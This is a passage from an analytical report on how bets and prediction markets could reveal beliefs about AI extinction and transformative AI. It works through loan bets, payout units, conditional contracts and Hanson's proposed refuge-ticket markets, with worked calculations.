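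The table converts the terms into yearly real rates. The last column is the chance of extinction at which the pessimist breaks even, if she discounts money at 2 percent a year and compares only spending now with repaying later. The calculations are this report's own, except that the 5.5 percent comes from Caplan and the 0.7 percent from Yudkowsky.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Due if humanity survives | Length | Real yearly rate | Break-even chance of extinction |
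|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reader and Yudkowsky, 2012 | $100 | $200 | 100 years | 0.7% | Gains even at zero |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 years | 21% | 46% |

### The simple break-even

The last column comes from a short formula:

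break-even chance = 1 − (money received × (1 + d)^T) ÷ repayment

Here d is the pessimist's discount rate and T is the number of years until she repays. At 2 percent a year, $100 now is worth as much to the pessimist as $129 in 13 years. Yudkowsky has to pay $200 if he survives, so he comes out ahead if his chance of having to pay is below 129 ÷ 200, or about 65 percent. That means a chance of extinction above about 35 percent.

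The yearly risk at which a bet breaks even is close to its real interest rate minus the discount rate. That risk is about 3.3 percent on Yudkowsky's terms and about 15 percent on Colbourn's (own calculation), so by this measure Colbourn has made a far stronger claim. Caplan calls the bet with Colbourn a much better deal for him, since he doubles his money in under four years. He also says that people worried about AI should find his defeat easier to foresee in 2026 than in 2017.

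The forum reader's bet already shows a problem with this reading. Yudkowsky calculated that he was paying 0.7 percent a year even if he was certain to lose. Anybody would accept a loan on those terms, so his acceptance isn't evidence about the end of the world.

### Why the chance of extinction cancels

The formula compares the bet with doing nothing, but people can also borrow from a bank and save in bonds. Suppose a woman can either take Yudkowsky's terms or borrow $100 from a bank for 13 years at a real rate of 4 percent. If she survives, she owes the bank $167 or the optimist $200. If everybody dies, she pays neither, so the bank loan is better whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 99 percent. If the bank charged 8 percent, she would owe it $272, and the bet would be better at either probability (own calculation).

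The optimist's side works the same way. If he is alive in 2030, his $100 will have grown to $129 in an inflation-linked bond at 2 percent, while the bet would give him $200. If he is dead, neither is any use to him. He should therefore prefer the bet whatever the chance of extinction, as long as he was going to save the money and trusts the pessimist to pay. The risk of extinction cancels here for the same reason that it cancels in the ratio between the prices of two contracts that pay on the same date.

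So the two will agree whenever the bet's rate lies between what he can earn on savings and what she pays to borrow. Two people could sign it whether they both think extinction is 90 percent likely or have never worried about it.

Caplan partly concedes this. He regards his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting. That was a decent guess when long-term real rates were far lower, but a bet on interest rates is very different from a bet on extinction.

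Yudkowsky's $200 rises with prices, so a comparison with a bank loan has to account for inflation. With inflation at 2 percent a year, the $200 would come to about $259 after 13 years, while $100 borrowed at 6 percent would grow to $213, making the bank loan the better deal (own calculation). An online commenter also arrived at $213 for the loan, but compared it with the unadjusted $200 and concluded that the bet was slightly cheaper.

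The risk of extinction cancels out in Grilo's own arithmetic. His savings were in a global stock fund, and he assumed a real return of 5 percent a year. At that rate €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 over 3.67 years, while Colbourn had promised €20,000. Grilo concluded that the bet was worth making if he could expect to receive at least 60 percent of the money. He needs that share only if humanity survives, because extinction would make both his fund and Colbourn's promise worthless. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, but he would have needed the same 60 percent if he had put it at one in ten.

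### Total borrowing and savings

People's beliefs about extinction should show in their total borrowing and saving. Suppose a woman will earn $500,000 in each of the next two decades and can borrow at a real rate of 5.5 percent. Her relative risk aversion is 1, and she discounts the second decade only for the chance that everyone dies before it begins. She borrows about $28,000 if she thinks extinction is 50 percent likely, and about $221,000 if she thinks it is 90 percent likely. Below about 41 percent, she saves instead (own calculation).

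If somebody now offers her $250 as a bet at 5 percent, she takes it and borrows $250 less from the bank, so her total borrowing stays the same. Taking the bet is therefore not evidence about her beliefs. The $28,000 is evidence about them, but only to someone who knows her expected income and how much she would have borrowed anyway.

Caplan writes that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the final years, and that anyone who took this view seriously obviously would be. The example suggests he is right about people who are nearly certain. But even an alarming risk of 10 or 20 percent gives no reason to borrow at ordinary rates. Banks also stop lending to most people long before $221,000 unless they have a house to pledge. Caplan's observation is still some evidence that people who claim to be 90 percent sure, but live as if they were saving for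 retirement, don't take their own view seriously.

A loan bet could also reveal the beliefs of a pessimist who has no other credit. If a bank won't lend to her at any interest rate, the bet does change what she spends, and the simple break-even applies. But she may want the money for reasons unrelated to extinction. A student who expects to spend twice as much in 2030 as today, and has a relative risk aversion of 1, values a later dollar half as much. The $200 repayment is then equivalent to her paying $77 today, so she gains from taking $100 even if she has no fear of extinction. An old man with no interest in his heirs and a 35 percent chance of dying before 2030 would break even on Yudkowsky's terms because of that chance alone (own calculation).

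Colbourn is close to this case. He has said that banks refuse to lend to him, whatever his assets, because his only income is irregular rent. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, a rate he feared might pass 15 percent. At those rates, he would owe between €14,200 and €16,700 on a €10,000 loan by the time his bet with Grilo falls due (own calculation). Under the bet, he promised €20,000 plus inflation. The bet therefore cost more than the loan would have, but it required no collateral.

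Colbourn gives two reasons. The first is that he expects a euro given to PauseAI in 2024 to do far more than twice as much good as one given in 2028. Someone who believes that would gain from a loan on these terms even if he were sure to survive. The second is that he wanted to back his views publicly with his own money. The chance of extinction matters a little to this second reason, because he pays for the publicity only if he survives. At the 50 percent chance he has mentioned, the extra cost of €3,300 to €5,800 counts half as much for him. But an observer can't infer anything from this without knowing how much Colbourn values the publicity.

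An experiment has come closer to isolating belief. In 2011 a religious group expected the world to end on 21 May. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered its members prizes of varying size, some payable before that day and some after it. Because the researchers were paying, nobody had to trust a believer to repay a debt. Because the prophecy named a day, the two payments could be so close together that ordinary interest hardly mattered. If a member turned down $50 in June for $5 in early May, to use invented figures, a shortage of cash could not plausibly explain the choice.

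The members' beliefs were extreme and sincere, and changing the sums had no effect on them, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016). This is good evidence of sincerity, but it can't give a precise probability, because finding a person's break-even point requires a price at which she changes her mind. The method would also work much less well for AI, because few people name a date and the two payments would have to be years apart.

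Contracts can also isolate the risk of a disaster that leaves survivors. In March 2025 a donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation. The real rate is again about 21 percent (own calculation). He owes each sum only if more than a billion people are alive on the date. If half a billion people were alive, he would owe nothing, while an ordinary lender would still want repayment.

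If the same borrower could take a plain five-year loan at 5 percent or one with this clause at 6 percent, the difference would imply a 4.6 percent risk-neutral probability that the population falls below a billion while lenders and courts survive (own calculation). Extinction doesn't affect this difference either, because neither loan would be repaid. Nobody seems to have offered both loans side by side.

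### Spending the money and still being able to repay

Money received early helps a pessimist only if she spends it early, which leads to an objection that critics of loan bets raised again in 2026. If she spends the money, the bet is bad for the optimist, who has no reason to expect her to have any left on the settlement date. If she sets aside enough to repay, the bet is bad for her, because she has locked up twice what she received until the end of the world.

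Jones's readers noticed a related problem in 2012. He had said that a person should be able to write uninsurance policies up to the value of what she owns. One reader answered that she could get the same result by selling everything and spending the proceeds.

One reply to the 2026 objection is that repayment could be due a year after the bet settles. The pessimist can then let her bank balance reach zero by the settlement date, and if she is still alive, she has a year to earn what she owes. Somebody asked how this differed from postponing the bet by a year, and the answer was that she knows the outcome at the start of that year, so she no longer has reason to spend as if it might be her last.

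This works for debts that are small next to a person's earnings. A nurse who earns $60,000 and can save a fifth of it could repay $12,000 after a year, so she could take a bet that pays her $6,000 now and requires her to repay double (own calculation). She could take a larger bet if she repaid in instalments. It doesn't work for a quarter of a million dollars, or if she has lost her job to an AI. A pessimist who is still alive in 2030 may also have moved her predicted date of extinction to 2032, and would then want to spend during the repayment year as well.

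The objection also assumes that the borrower is nearly certain of extinction. Colbourn said he plans to keep about half of his investments for the long run, because he puts the chance of surviving the next five years at about half. A borrower with that view would keep savings anyway and could repay the loan from them. Colbourn also expected his start-up stakes and cryptocurrency to more than triple in value by 2028 if people survive, so Grilo was relying partly on those investments doing well.

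### Default, collateral and heirs

Grilo expected to receive 90 percent of the promised sum, well above the 60 percent he needed. He had private information about Colbourn's finances and found his motives reassuring. Other people were more cautious. By April 2024, Colbourn had been offering on X for nearly a year to take any amount up to $250,000 and repay double in five years, and one person had accepted, for about $30. After Grilo published his bet, several people offered Colbourn thousands of dollars and one offered up to six figures, but some wanted a building as security.

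Colbourn might go broke, or he might choose not to repay. One commenter pointed out that a person who expects the world to end within four years, and who thinks money can help prevent it, should spend everything and accept a ruined reputation in the unlikely event of surviving. So the more sincerely a borrower holds this belief, the riskier it is to lend to them. Colbourn rejected this reasoning, saying that sacrificing shared trust for short-term gain was how the danger from AI arose. Grilo answered that he expected 2027 to look much like 2024, in which case Colbourn wouldn't be much more frightened than before and would repay.

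A lender who can't rely on the borrower's character charges extra for the risk of default, which makes the rate even harder to interpret. Suppose safe real rates are 2 percent and a five-year loan bet trades at 15 percent. An optimist who thinks the borrower has a 55 percent chance of repaying if everyone survives would find this rate roughly fair (own calculation). A newspaper could easily mistake the 15 percent for a measure of how much the market fears AI.

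Collateral protects the lender but can remove the borrower's reason to take the bet. If Colbourn had left €20,000 with a third party until 2028 in exchange for €10,000 now, he would have had €10,000 less to use before the date that worries him. A commenter on Grilo's post made this point to Colbourn, saying he'd do better to skip the bet and give his own money to PauseAI. Contracts that run automatically on a cryptocurrency network need more than €20,000 in collateral, because the pledged coins might fall in price.

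Collateral works much better if the pessimist can use it while it is pledged. One of Jones's readers suggested a mortgage, since the pessimist needs somewhere to live before the apocalypse and would have both the house and the cash. Another, who found it odd that survivalists weren't deep in debt, proposed borrowing heavily from a distant bank against remote farmland, with the whole debt due at the end of the loan. If society collapses, the pessimist keeps the land and nobody collects the debt.

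Colbourn looked into pledging a rental house in Manchester, but heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court wouldn't enforce the contract. A commenter said the contract was really an ordinary promissory note secured by a mortgage, with a single payment after five years, and suggested calling it that. He argued that the extinction clause is unnecessary because nobody performs a contract after extinction. Calling it a promissory note would make it easier for a court to recognize, but might also bring in the rules on mortgage lending, including limits on interest that a rate of 15 or 20 percent could break. The 2025 agreement instead used a deed for a conditional gift, though the donor who shared the template warned that he wasn't a lawyer.

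An extinction bet needs a clause for the death of either party, or it turns into a bet on one person's health. In the 2017 contract, Caplan's heirs inherit his claim, and Yudkowsky's main heir inherits the debt if he receives more than $200 from the estate. Colbourn's heirs are also bound, and if Grilo can't choose a recipient, the money goes to the last organization he named.

### Publicity

Neither side makes these bets mainly for the money. Yudkowsky joked that he hoped to use Caplan's unbroken record of winning public bets to save the world, and the terms required Caplan to say in his announcement that Yudkowsky strongly prefers that the world not be destroyed. Caplan's record is part of his public identity, and another bet adds to it. Colbourn thought a small sum wouldn't attract attention after 2017. He would have preferred to bet against someone who dismisses AI risk altogether rather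 than a donor from his own circles.

Some commenters on his bet objected to this. They thought people shouldn't present a financially bad bet as a measure of belief when they hope to make up the loss in publicity for their cause, because others then learn less from bets in general. Colbourn denied that the bet was financially bad by his own estimates. Both can be right, because with a 50 percent chance of never repaying, €10,000 now for €20,000 later is about an even trade, but a cheaper loan would have been a better deal.

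Publicity helps with enforcement. Colbourn said that he values his public reputation more than the sums involved, and a campaigner who defaulted in 2028 would embarrass his own movement. An anonymous trader has no such reason to pay, so an exchange, or anyone lending to a stranger, would have to demand collateral. This is probably why loan bets have remained private agreements between people who know of each other. Some writers on AI risk suggest bets on policies instead, which would pay out while people are still alive to use the money.

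### Clauses for a usable contract

The existing bets leave out some of these terms, and none includes all of them.

- **Amount and rate.** The contract should state the sum, the day it is paid and the yearly real rate, so that both sides can compare it with a bank loan and a bond.
- **Inflation.** It should name the price index and the two months to compare, with a replacement if the index ends. A contract in euros should normally use European prices, though Grilo's uses American ones.
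- **Survival.** The test should be easy to check, such as a population above a billion on a given day, with a named person to decide doubtful cases. The cause of extinction can be left out.
- **Two dates.** The bet settles on one day and repayment falls due later, with interest or instalments in between. A year suits a debt that the borrower could earn back in that time.
- **Security.** The borrower should pledge something she can keep using, such as a house, and a lawyer in the place where it stands should register the claim.
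- **Legal form.** An unconditional loan or a conditional gift is likely to be easier to enforce than a wager. Somebody should check the local rules on gambling, lending and interest.
- **Death.** The estates of both parties take over the debt and the claim, and the lender names a recipient in case he has no heirs.
- **Default.** The contract should set the extra interest for late payment and say who may announce publicly that a party hasn't paid.
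- **Other borrowing.** If the bet is meant to reveal a belief, the borrower should disclose the best rate she could get elsewhere and her total debt before and after. Without these, the signed contract shows only that two people agreed on an interest rate.

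## Choosing the payout and the conditions of a bet on transformative AI

A loan bet avoids the problem that nobody can collect after extinction. If people survive transformative AI, the winner of an ordinary bet can probably collect, but the prize may matter much less or much more to her than her stake did. The bettors can reduce this mismatch by choosing another payout unit, such as shares instead of dollars. They can also bet only on what happens if transformative AI arrives.

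### What the bet should pay in

Ideally, the prize would be worth about as much to the winner if the event happens as if it doesn't, so that k is about 1. The earlier formula for k works for any payout unit, with the buying power of the prize in place of a dollar's.

Suppose transformative AI made the world economy ten times larger. An investor's consumption would also grow tenfold, while the translator from the earlier example would lose her job and consume a third less. The table assumes that payment is certain, shares keep pace with the economy, landowners' share of income doubles, and computing power becomes 90 percent cheaper relative to other goods (own calculation).

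| Payout | Buying power in the boom, compared with no boom | k for the investor, risk aversion 1 | k for the investor, risk aversion 2 | k for the translator, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, steady prices | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.25 |
| Dollars, prices fall by 90% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 22.5 |
| Dollars, prices rise tenfold | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| Inflation-indexed dollars | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.25 |
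| Shares | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 22.5 |
| Fixed share of world output | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 22.5 |
| Land | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 45 |
| Computing power | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.23 |

No payout suits both people. With a risk aversion of 2, the investor needs a prize that buys a hundred times as much in the boom, and the translator needs one that buys less than half as much. Any unit that brings his k closer to 1 from below pushes hers further above it. Two people who know each other's circumstances can pick a unit for a private bet, but an exchange has to pick one for everybody. (The table also leaves out state-dependent utility, the possibility that a prize loses its appeal for reasons unrelated to wealth.)

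Indexing the prize to inflation protects the winner only against rising prices. If prices fell by 90 percent, a $1,000 indexed prize would shrink to $100, and the investor would be worse off than with a prize fixed in dollars. The index could also become unreliable, because statisticians build it by comparing the prices of similar goods over time, and they can't do that well when most of what people buy is new.

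A payout set as a fixed share of world output needs no price index. The contract could pay, for example, one hundred-billionth of world output in the year the bet is settled, in that year's money. Somebody still has to measure the output, and production that no human buys or sells would raise the payout without making anyone richer.

Shares are a practical payout because a bettor who might owe them can buy them on the day of the bet and hold them until it ends, so she can pay however high they rise. A bettor who would have owned shares anyway also loses nothing by waiting. Private companies might earn most of the profits, though. Land avoids this problem, but it is hard to divide into small prizes, and a claim to it depends on courts to enforce it.

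*Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet between Caplan and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett with payouts tied to the stock market. If world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043, Caplan owes Barnett whatever $2,000 put into the S&P 500 in July 2023 has grown to. Otherwise Barnett owes him the value of $500 invested on the same day. Caplan chose shares because, if Barnett is right, "$2,000 nominal will be a trivial sum in 2043". Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, at $4,000 against $1,000, which Barnett can also win if world energy use jumps by 30 percent.

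### Computing power as a currency

A payout in computing power would be poor insurance for the translator, though it may seem the natural currency of an AI economy because AI workers run on it. If AI takes her job because computing has become cheap, the prize will be worth little when she needs it.

The value of computing time is also unstable. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip cost $8 in early 2024 and less than $2 in late 2025. A bet that paid 1,000 hours would have lost more than three-quarters of its value in under two years, even though AI had not transformed the economy. The H100 price later recovered to $2.77, while an hour on the newer B200 cost $5.86. Contracts also differ by server, location and length as well as by chip, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*.

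Markets in computing power are only starting. The Chicago exchange operator CME plans futures on 730 hours of H100 or B200 time, about a month's use of one chip, for dates up to 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. CME had hoped to start in early October 2026 but didn't get regulatory approval in time, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. In December, Compute Desk (2026) announced what it called the first such futures on a trading venue regulated in the EU, open only to professional traders.

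Both kinds of futures contract pay dollars according to an index of rental prices, so the winner receives no computing time. A bet could use the same indexes to set its payout, but one that ran to 2035 would need a rule for replacing the H100 with a later chip.

### The feast-or-famine bet

Caplan used inflation-indexed dollars in a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy drastically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, published the terms:

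- Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year up to the end of 2044, real world output was plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.
- Caplan decides what is plausible. He will try to count production that official statistics miss, such as AI systems building things in space for purposes of their own.
- Both sums rise with American consumer prices, and the loser must pay and publicly concede within three months of a clear result.
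- If either man dies or becomes incapacitated first, nobody pays. A backup judge named by Caplan still declares a winner.

A reader of Caplan's post asked whether the stakes imply that Karnofsky thinks he has more than a one-in-six chance of winning. That would follow if a dollar were worth the same to him however 2044 turns out.

Suppose instead that his consumption grows in proportion to world output and that his relative risk aversion is 2. If output quadruples, he consumes four times as much as in 2024, so $5,000 matters as much to him as $313 did then. If his risk aversion is 1, it matters as much as $1,250 did.

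But the world would also be richer than today if he lost his $1,000. At ordinary growth of 3 percent a year, output in 2044 would be 1.8 times its 2024 level, so a feast would make him 2.2 times as rich as he would otherwise be. His $5,000 would then be worth about as much to him as $1,020 in an ordinary 2044. Since he risks $1,000, he needs about a 50 percent chance of a feast to break even, or 31 percent if his risk aversion is 1 (own calculation).

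If a famine cut output to half its 2024 level, he would be 3.6 times poorer than in the ordinary 2044, and $5,000 would be worth about $65,000 to him. If only 6 percent of his wins were famines in which Caplan paid in full, k would be 1 and the one-in-six reading would be correct. If all of his wins were such famines, he would break even at a chance of about 1.5 percent (own calculation). The stakes alone are therefore consistent with almost any probability up to one-half.

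The death clause weakens the famine side of the bet, because a catastrophe that halved world output could easily kill one of the bettors and cancel the payment when the survivor most needed it. Extinction would also meet the famine condition, but nobody would be left to pay.

The test also lets Caplan use his judgment to count strange kinds of output, but he has to use the official price index to work out what he owes. If the payments rose with world output instead, Karnofsky would receive at least $20,000 in a feast, and Caplan would receive about $1,800 in an ordinary 2044. Karnofsky would then break even at a 31 percent chance of a feast instead of 50 percent with a risk aversion of 2, and at exactly one in six with a risk aversion of 1 (own calculation).

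A lower threshold can also bring k closer to 1. In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The summary of terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), converts the 4:1 odds to a probability of 20 percent. If the winners had a risk aversion of 2 and were 15 percent richer than the year before, instead of 2 percent, their break-even probability would be 24 percent (own calculation). It would be higher if they already expected much more growth to follow.

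The terms count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems, and call for a neutral arbiter if the government stops publishing the output figures. They name no replacement for the consumer price index, which adjusts the payments. If MacAskill wins, Moll will donate $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. Such a charity might need money more after the boom than before it. If MacAskill loses, he pays $10,000 in cash, so k depends on how he values the donation relative to his own cash.

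### Bitcoin, euros and Australian dollars

The payout unit matters just as much when the event is the collapse of a currency. In March 2023, a Twitter user known as James Medlock offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. He later told Quartz that the offer was a joke. If he lost, hyperinflation would have made the $1 million he owed worth very little.

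The investor Balaji Srinivasan accepted but changed the payout. In the tweets Flux quotes, Medlock would put up one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, and Srinivasan would put up $1 million for 90 days. If the dollar collapsed, Srinivasan would win the bitcoin rather than dollars. He also asked for a custodian who could still settle the bet after a collapse.

The bettors also used bitcoin's price as the test, and Srinivasan would win if it reached $1 million. The economics writer Noah Smith pointed out that hyperinflation might destroy bitcoin's value too. Srinivasan would then lose the bet despite being right about the dollar, and the prize would be worthless.

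Paying the prize in bitcoin made it worth winning, but the odds were very poor. If a bitcoin kept its buying power through hyperinflation, Srinivasan needed to be more than 97 percent sure of winning. If its buying power rose tenfold, he still needed to be 79 percent sure. He could instead have spent the $1 million on about 38 bitcoins, which he would have kept whatever happened to the dollar (own calculation).

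He conceded well before the 90 days were up, when a bitcoin cost $28,517. According to The Block (2023), he paid $500,000 each to Medlock, the charity GiveDirectly and the bitcoin research center Chaincode Labs. He described the payment as a "provably costly signal" that something was wrong with the economy. His stake is therefore as poor a guide to his exact belief as Colbourn's publicity was.

Credit insurance on governments gives much better evidence about payout units, because professionals trade insurance against the same event in two currencies. The buyer of this insurance, called a credit default swap, pays a yearly premium and receives compensation if a government defaults on its debt. *A credit-based theory of the currency risk premium* (Della Corte, Jeanneret and Patelli, 2023) compared the dollar and euro versions of this insurance for 16 eurozone governments.

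On 2 January 2012, a year's insurance against a Spanish default cost 3.39 percent of the insured sum in dollars and 2.66 percent in euros. For the same premium, a buyer could therefore get 1.27 times as much cover in euros. The two policies are equally good value only if the euro would be worth 1 ÷ 1.27, or about 78 percent, of its old value after a default. So the prices imply an expected fall of about 21.5 percent:

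expected fall = (dollar premium − euro premium) ÷ dollar premium

The chance of a Spanish default doesn't appear in the formula because it affects both premiums equally. For France, Germany and the Netherlands, the implied fall averaged between 27.6 and 30.5 percent from 2010 to 2019. This was larger than for most weaker governments, which makes sense because a German default would probably threaten the euro itself. These figures are risk-neutral, so they give extra weight to defaults in which investors would need money most.

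An exchange could do the same for transformative AI. Suppose a YES share that pays a dollar costs 20 cents, and one that pays a slice of a stock fund now worth a dollar costs 60 cents. The ratio of the two prices implies that traders expect the slice to be worth about $3 if the event happens, again in risk-neutral terms (own calculation). This estimate would help anyone choosing between the two units, and it would replace one of the guesses in the table above. It wouldn't show how likely the event is, because the event's probability cancels out of the ratio.

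The Australian trader in the earlier nuclear war example wanted a contract of this kind. She thought an exchange could create one using currency futures, but nobody offered it. If a YES share on nuclear war cost 2 American cents when it paid one American dollar, and 3 American cents when it paid one American dollar's worth of Australian dollars at today's exchange rate, traders would expect the American dollar to lose a third of its value against the Australian dollar in a war (own calculation).

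### Betting inside the worlds with transformative AI

A conditional contract settles normally if a stated condition holds and refunds every stake if it doesn't. Suppose traders think transformative AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving within five years and that a dollar will be worth a hundredth as much if it does (k = 0.01). An ordinary contract on its arrival trades at about 0.4 cents. A second contract pays out if an American company built the system and refunds stakes if transformative AI doesn't arrive. If traders think an American company has a 40 percent chance of building it, given that it arrives, this contract trades at 40 cents, provided that stakes earn full interest (own calculation).

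A refund leaves the buyer where she started, so she only has to consider the worlds with transformative AI. If she pays 40 cents, she has a 40 percent chance of gaining 60 cents in those worlds and a 60 percent chance of losing 40, so her expected gain equals her expected loss. Each of those cents is worth only a hundredth of a cent today, but that shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion, so they still balance. This argument works for any positive k, but fails when k is zero because then neither the gain nor the loss matters.

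In theory, two ordinary contracts give the same information. One pays if transformative AI arrives, and would trade at about 0.43 cents. The other pays if transformative AI arrives *and* an American company built it, and would trade at about 0.17 cents, or 40 percent as much. But Kalshi's smallest price is 1 cent, so neither could trade there at its proper price.

The cancellation works only if money is worth about the same whichever way the question turns out. That is plausible for a question about a company's nationality but not for one about unemployment. Suppose traders think there is a 40 percent chance that mass unemployment would follow transformative AI. If a dollar would be worth 4 to them with mass unemployment and 0.05 in shared abundance, the conditional contract would trade at 98 cents (own calculation). A contract on whether humanity survives transformative AI is even less informative,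 because its price, like that of any extinction contract, would be the same whatever people believed.

### What a conditional contract costs

The worst effect of a small k is that traders have little reason to be right. Suppose a woman thinks the 40-cent contract is worth 50 cents and buys $1,000 of it. She expects to gain $250 if transformative AI arrives, which has a 30 percent chance, and each of those dollars is worth a cent to her today. Her research is therefore worth about 75 cents to her today (own calculation).

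But she gives up interest, mostly in the worlds where money keeps its full value. If the exchange paid no interest for five years and she could earn 4 percent elsewhere, the lost interest would wipe out any such gain. A trader who put the American company's chances at exactly 40 percent would pay at most 0.8 cents for YES and 1.2 cents for NO, so any YES price from 0.8 to 98.8 cents could persist. Even if every payment and refund earned 3.5 percent a year, only half a percentage point less than elsewhere, the range would still run from 6 to 91 cents (own calculation), which would make the price almost meaningless.

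Markets could reduce this problem by letting people bet with shares in the condition itself. The holder of a YES share on transformative AI could split it into one share that pays a dollar if an American company built the system and one that pays a dollar if somebody else did, and traders would exchange these for each other. Both pay on the same date and only in worlds with transformative AI, so lost interest affects them equally, and the American share should still be worth 40 percent of the original. But somebody has to sell the original YES shares and lock up nearly a dollar for each one. If that money earned no interest, the seller would want about 18 cents a share (own calculation), so there might be few shares to split.

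Few people trade when there is so little to gain. Manifold's question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is about whether Yudkowsky will then admit he was wrong. Its condition sensibly excludes extinction. The market showed a 34 percent chance on 375 units of play money, and it doesn't close until 2300.

People also misread conditional prices as the effect of the condition. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will look alarming in the next few years. If it does, a government passes a safety law 80 percent of the time, and the law cuts the chance of a serious accident from 30 to 20 percent. If AI looks harmless, the government passes the law 10 percent of the time, and the law cuts the chance from 3 to 2 percent. A contract on an accident that refunds stakes unless the law passes would trade at 18 cents, and one that refunds stakes unless the law fails would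 trade at 8 (own calculation, with k at 1 throughout). The law reduces the danger by a third in both cases, but the prices make it look as though the law more than doubles the danger, because governments mostly pass it when the danger is already high. The difference between the two prices would measure the law's effect only if something unrelated to the danger, such as a lottery, decided whether the law passed.

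## Writing contracts that settle before the event or on other forecasts

The bets in the last section settle only once transformative AI has arrived or a deadline has passed. A bet can also settle earlier, on something that happens while people can still use the money, such as a smaller disaster, a new law or a change in somebody else's forecast. The winner then collects in a world much like today's, so k is usually close to 1. But inferring a probability of extinction from the price of such a bet requires an extra assumption about how the event is linked to extinction, and no trader has to back that assumption with money.

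### Tickets to a disaster shelter

Robin Hanson, the economist who bet with Fox, looked for something that people can buy now and that stays valuable until shortly before the end of the world. In *Refuge Markets* he suggested tickets to an underground refuge, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. It would house forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians, and thirty amateurs, who would need a ticket for a particular period.

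If people began to fear a disaster in 2035, a refuge ticket for that year would get more expensive, and its owner could sell it at a profit long before then. Unlike a YES share on extinction, the ticket is valuable even to its last holder, because it gives them a place in the refuge.

Hanson's later version, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, puts the cost of a shelter that could support 36 people for four years at $2 million, or less than $14,000 per person per year. He would pair each refuge with a resort, a cheap hotel nearby that offers an equally plain life and little protection. Ticket holders report to the resort, and staff take them down to the refuge. When the experts who run the refuge decide that a disaster has begun, they seal everyone inside.

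The price of a refuge ticket also depends on interest rates, the local economy and how rich people are. Those affect the price of a resort ticket for the same date in roughly the same way. Hanson therefore proposes a subsidized dealer who swaps one kind of ticket for the other, and he reads the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket as the measure of danger. That number is roughly:

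ratio = 1 + chance of a disaster × chance of getting in × (value of a place inside ÷ value of the resort stay)

Suppose a month at the resort is worth $1,000, and a place in the refuge during a disaster is worth $1 million. If the chance of a disaster that month is 1 in 10,000 and a ticket holder has a 50 percent chance of getting in, a refuge ticket is worth $50 more than a resort ticket, and the ratio of their prices is 1.05. The ratio stays at 1.05 if interest rates rise and both tickets lose a fifth of their price, but it rises to 1.10 if the chance of a disaster doubles (own calculation).

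The ratio is a much better guide to whether the danger has doubled than to how large it is. If a place inside is worth $10 million, a ratio of 1.05 implies a chance of 1 in 100,000. If it is worth $1 million but ticket holders have only a 10 percent chance of getting in, the same ratio implies 1 in 2,000 (own calculation). An extinction contract fails because k is zero, but a refuge ticket has the opposite problem, since a place inside is worth far more in a disaster than a hotel room is in ordinary times, and nobody knows how much more.

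Some ticket holders may not reach the refuge in time, so Hanson suggests selling several tickets for each place at different priorities and watching their total price. If the first-priority holder doesn't show up, the place goes to the second. If each holder's chance of arriving falls from 80 to 50 percent, the total price of three tickets for a place falls by only 12 percent, while the price of a ticket sold alone would fall by 38 percent (own calculation).

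The managers might also turn ticket holders away. Hanson replies that prices are useful as long as holders have a substantial chance of getting in, and that refusals distort a comparison between two policies only if one policy makes refusals more likely. He asks which policy would do that. A commenter on his earlier post had already given an example. Hanson had imagined a ticket valid only if the United States and Russia had just broken off diplomatic relations, and the commenter expected the authorities to confiscate all the tickets at that point. If the break made a disaster four times as likely but cut a holder's chance of getting in from 40 to 10 percent, the two effects would cancel, and the ratio would show no extra danger (own calculation).

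Some dangers would also reach people inside the refuge. Fox pointed out that ticket prices are informative only about futures in which shelters help. An AI that hunted down survivors would make refuge and resort tickets equally worthless, so growing fear of it would lower both prices and leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio could at best track the risk of pandemics, nuclear wars and similar disasters. Hanson suggests building refuges of different strengths, so that the differences between their ticket prices show how bad a disaster traders expect. He says he doesn't know how to correct for the number of shelter places in an area, or how to combine the ratios from many refuges into one figure.

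### Warnings and smaller disasters

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises an objection that would remain even if every refuge honored its tickets. (Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to let betting markets guide policy, and an xrisk is a risk to humanity's survival.) Traders who overestimate such a risk gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and even then they pay only in a few cases.

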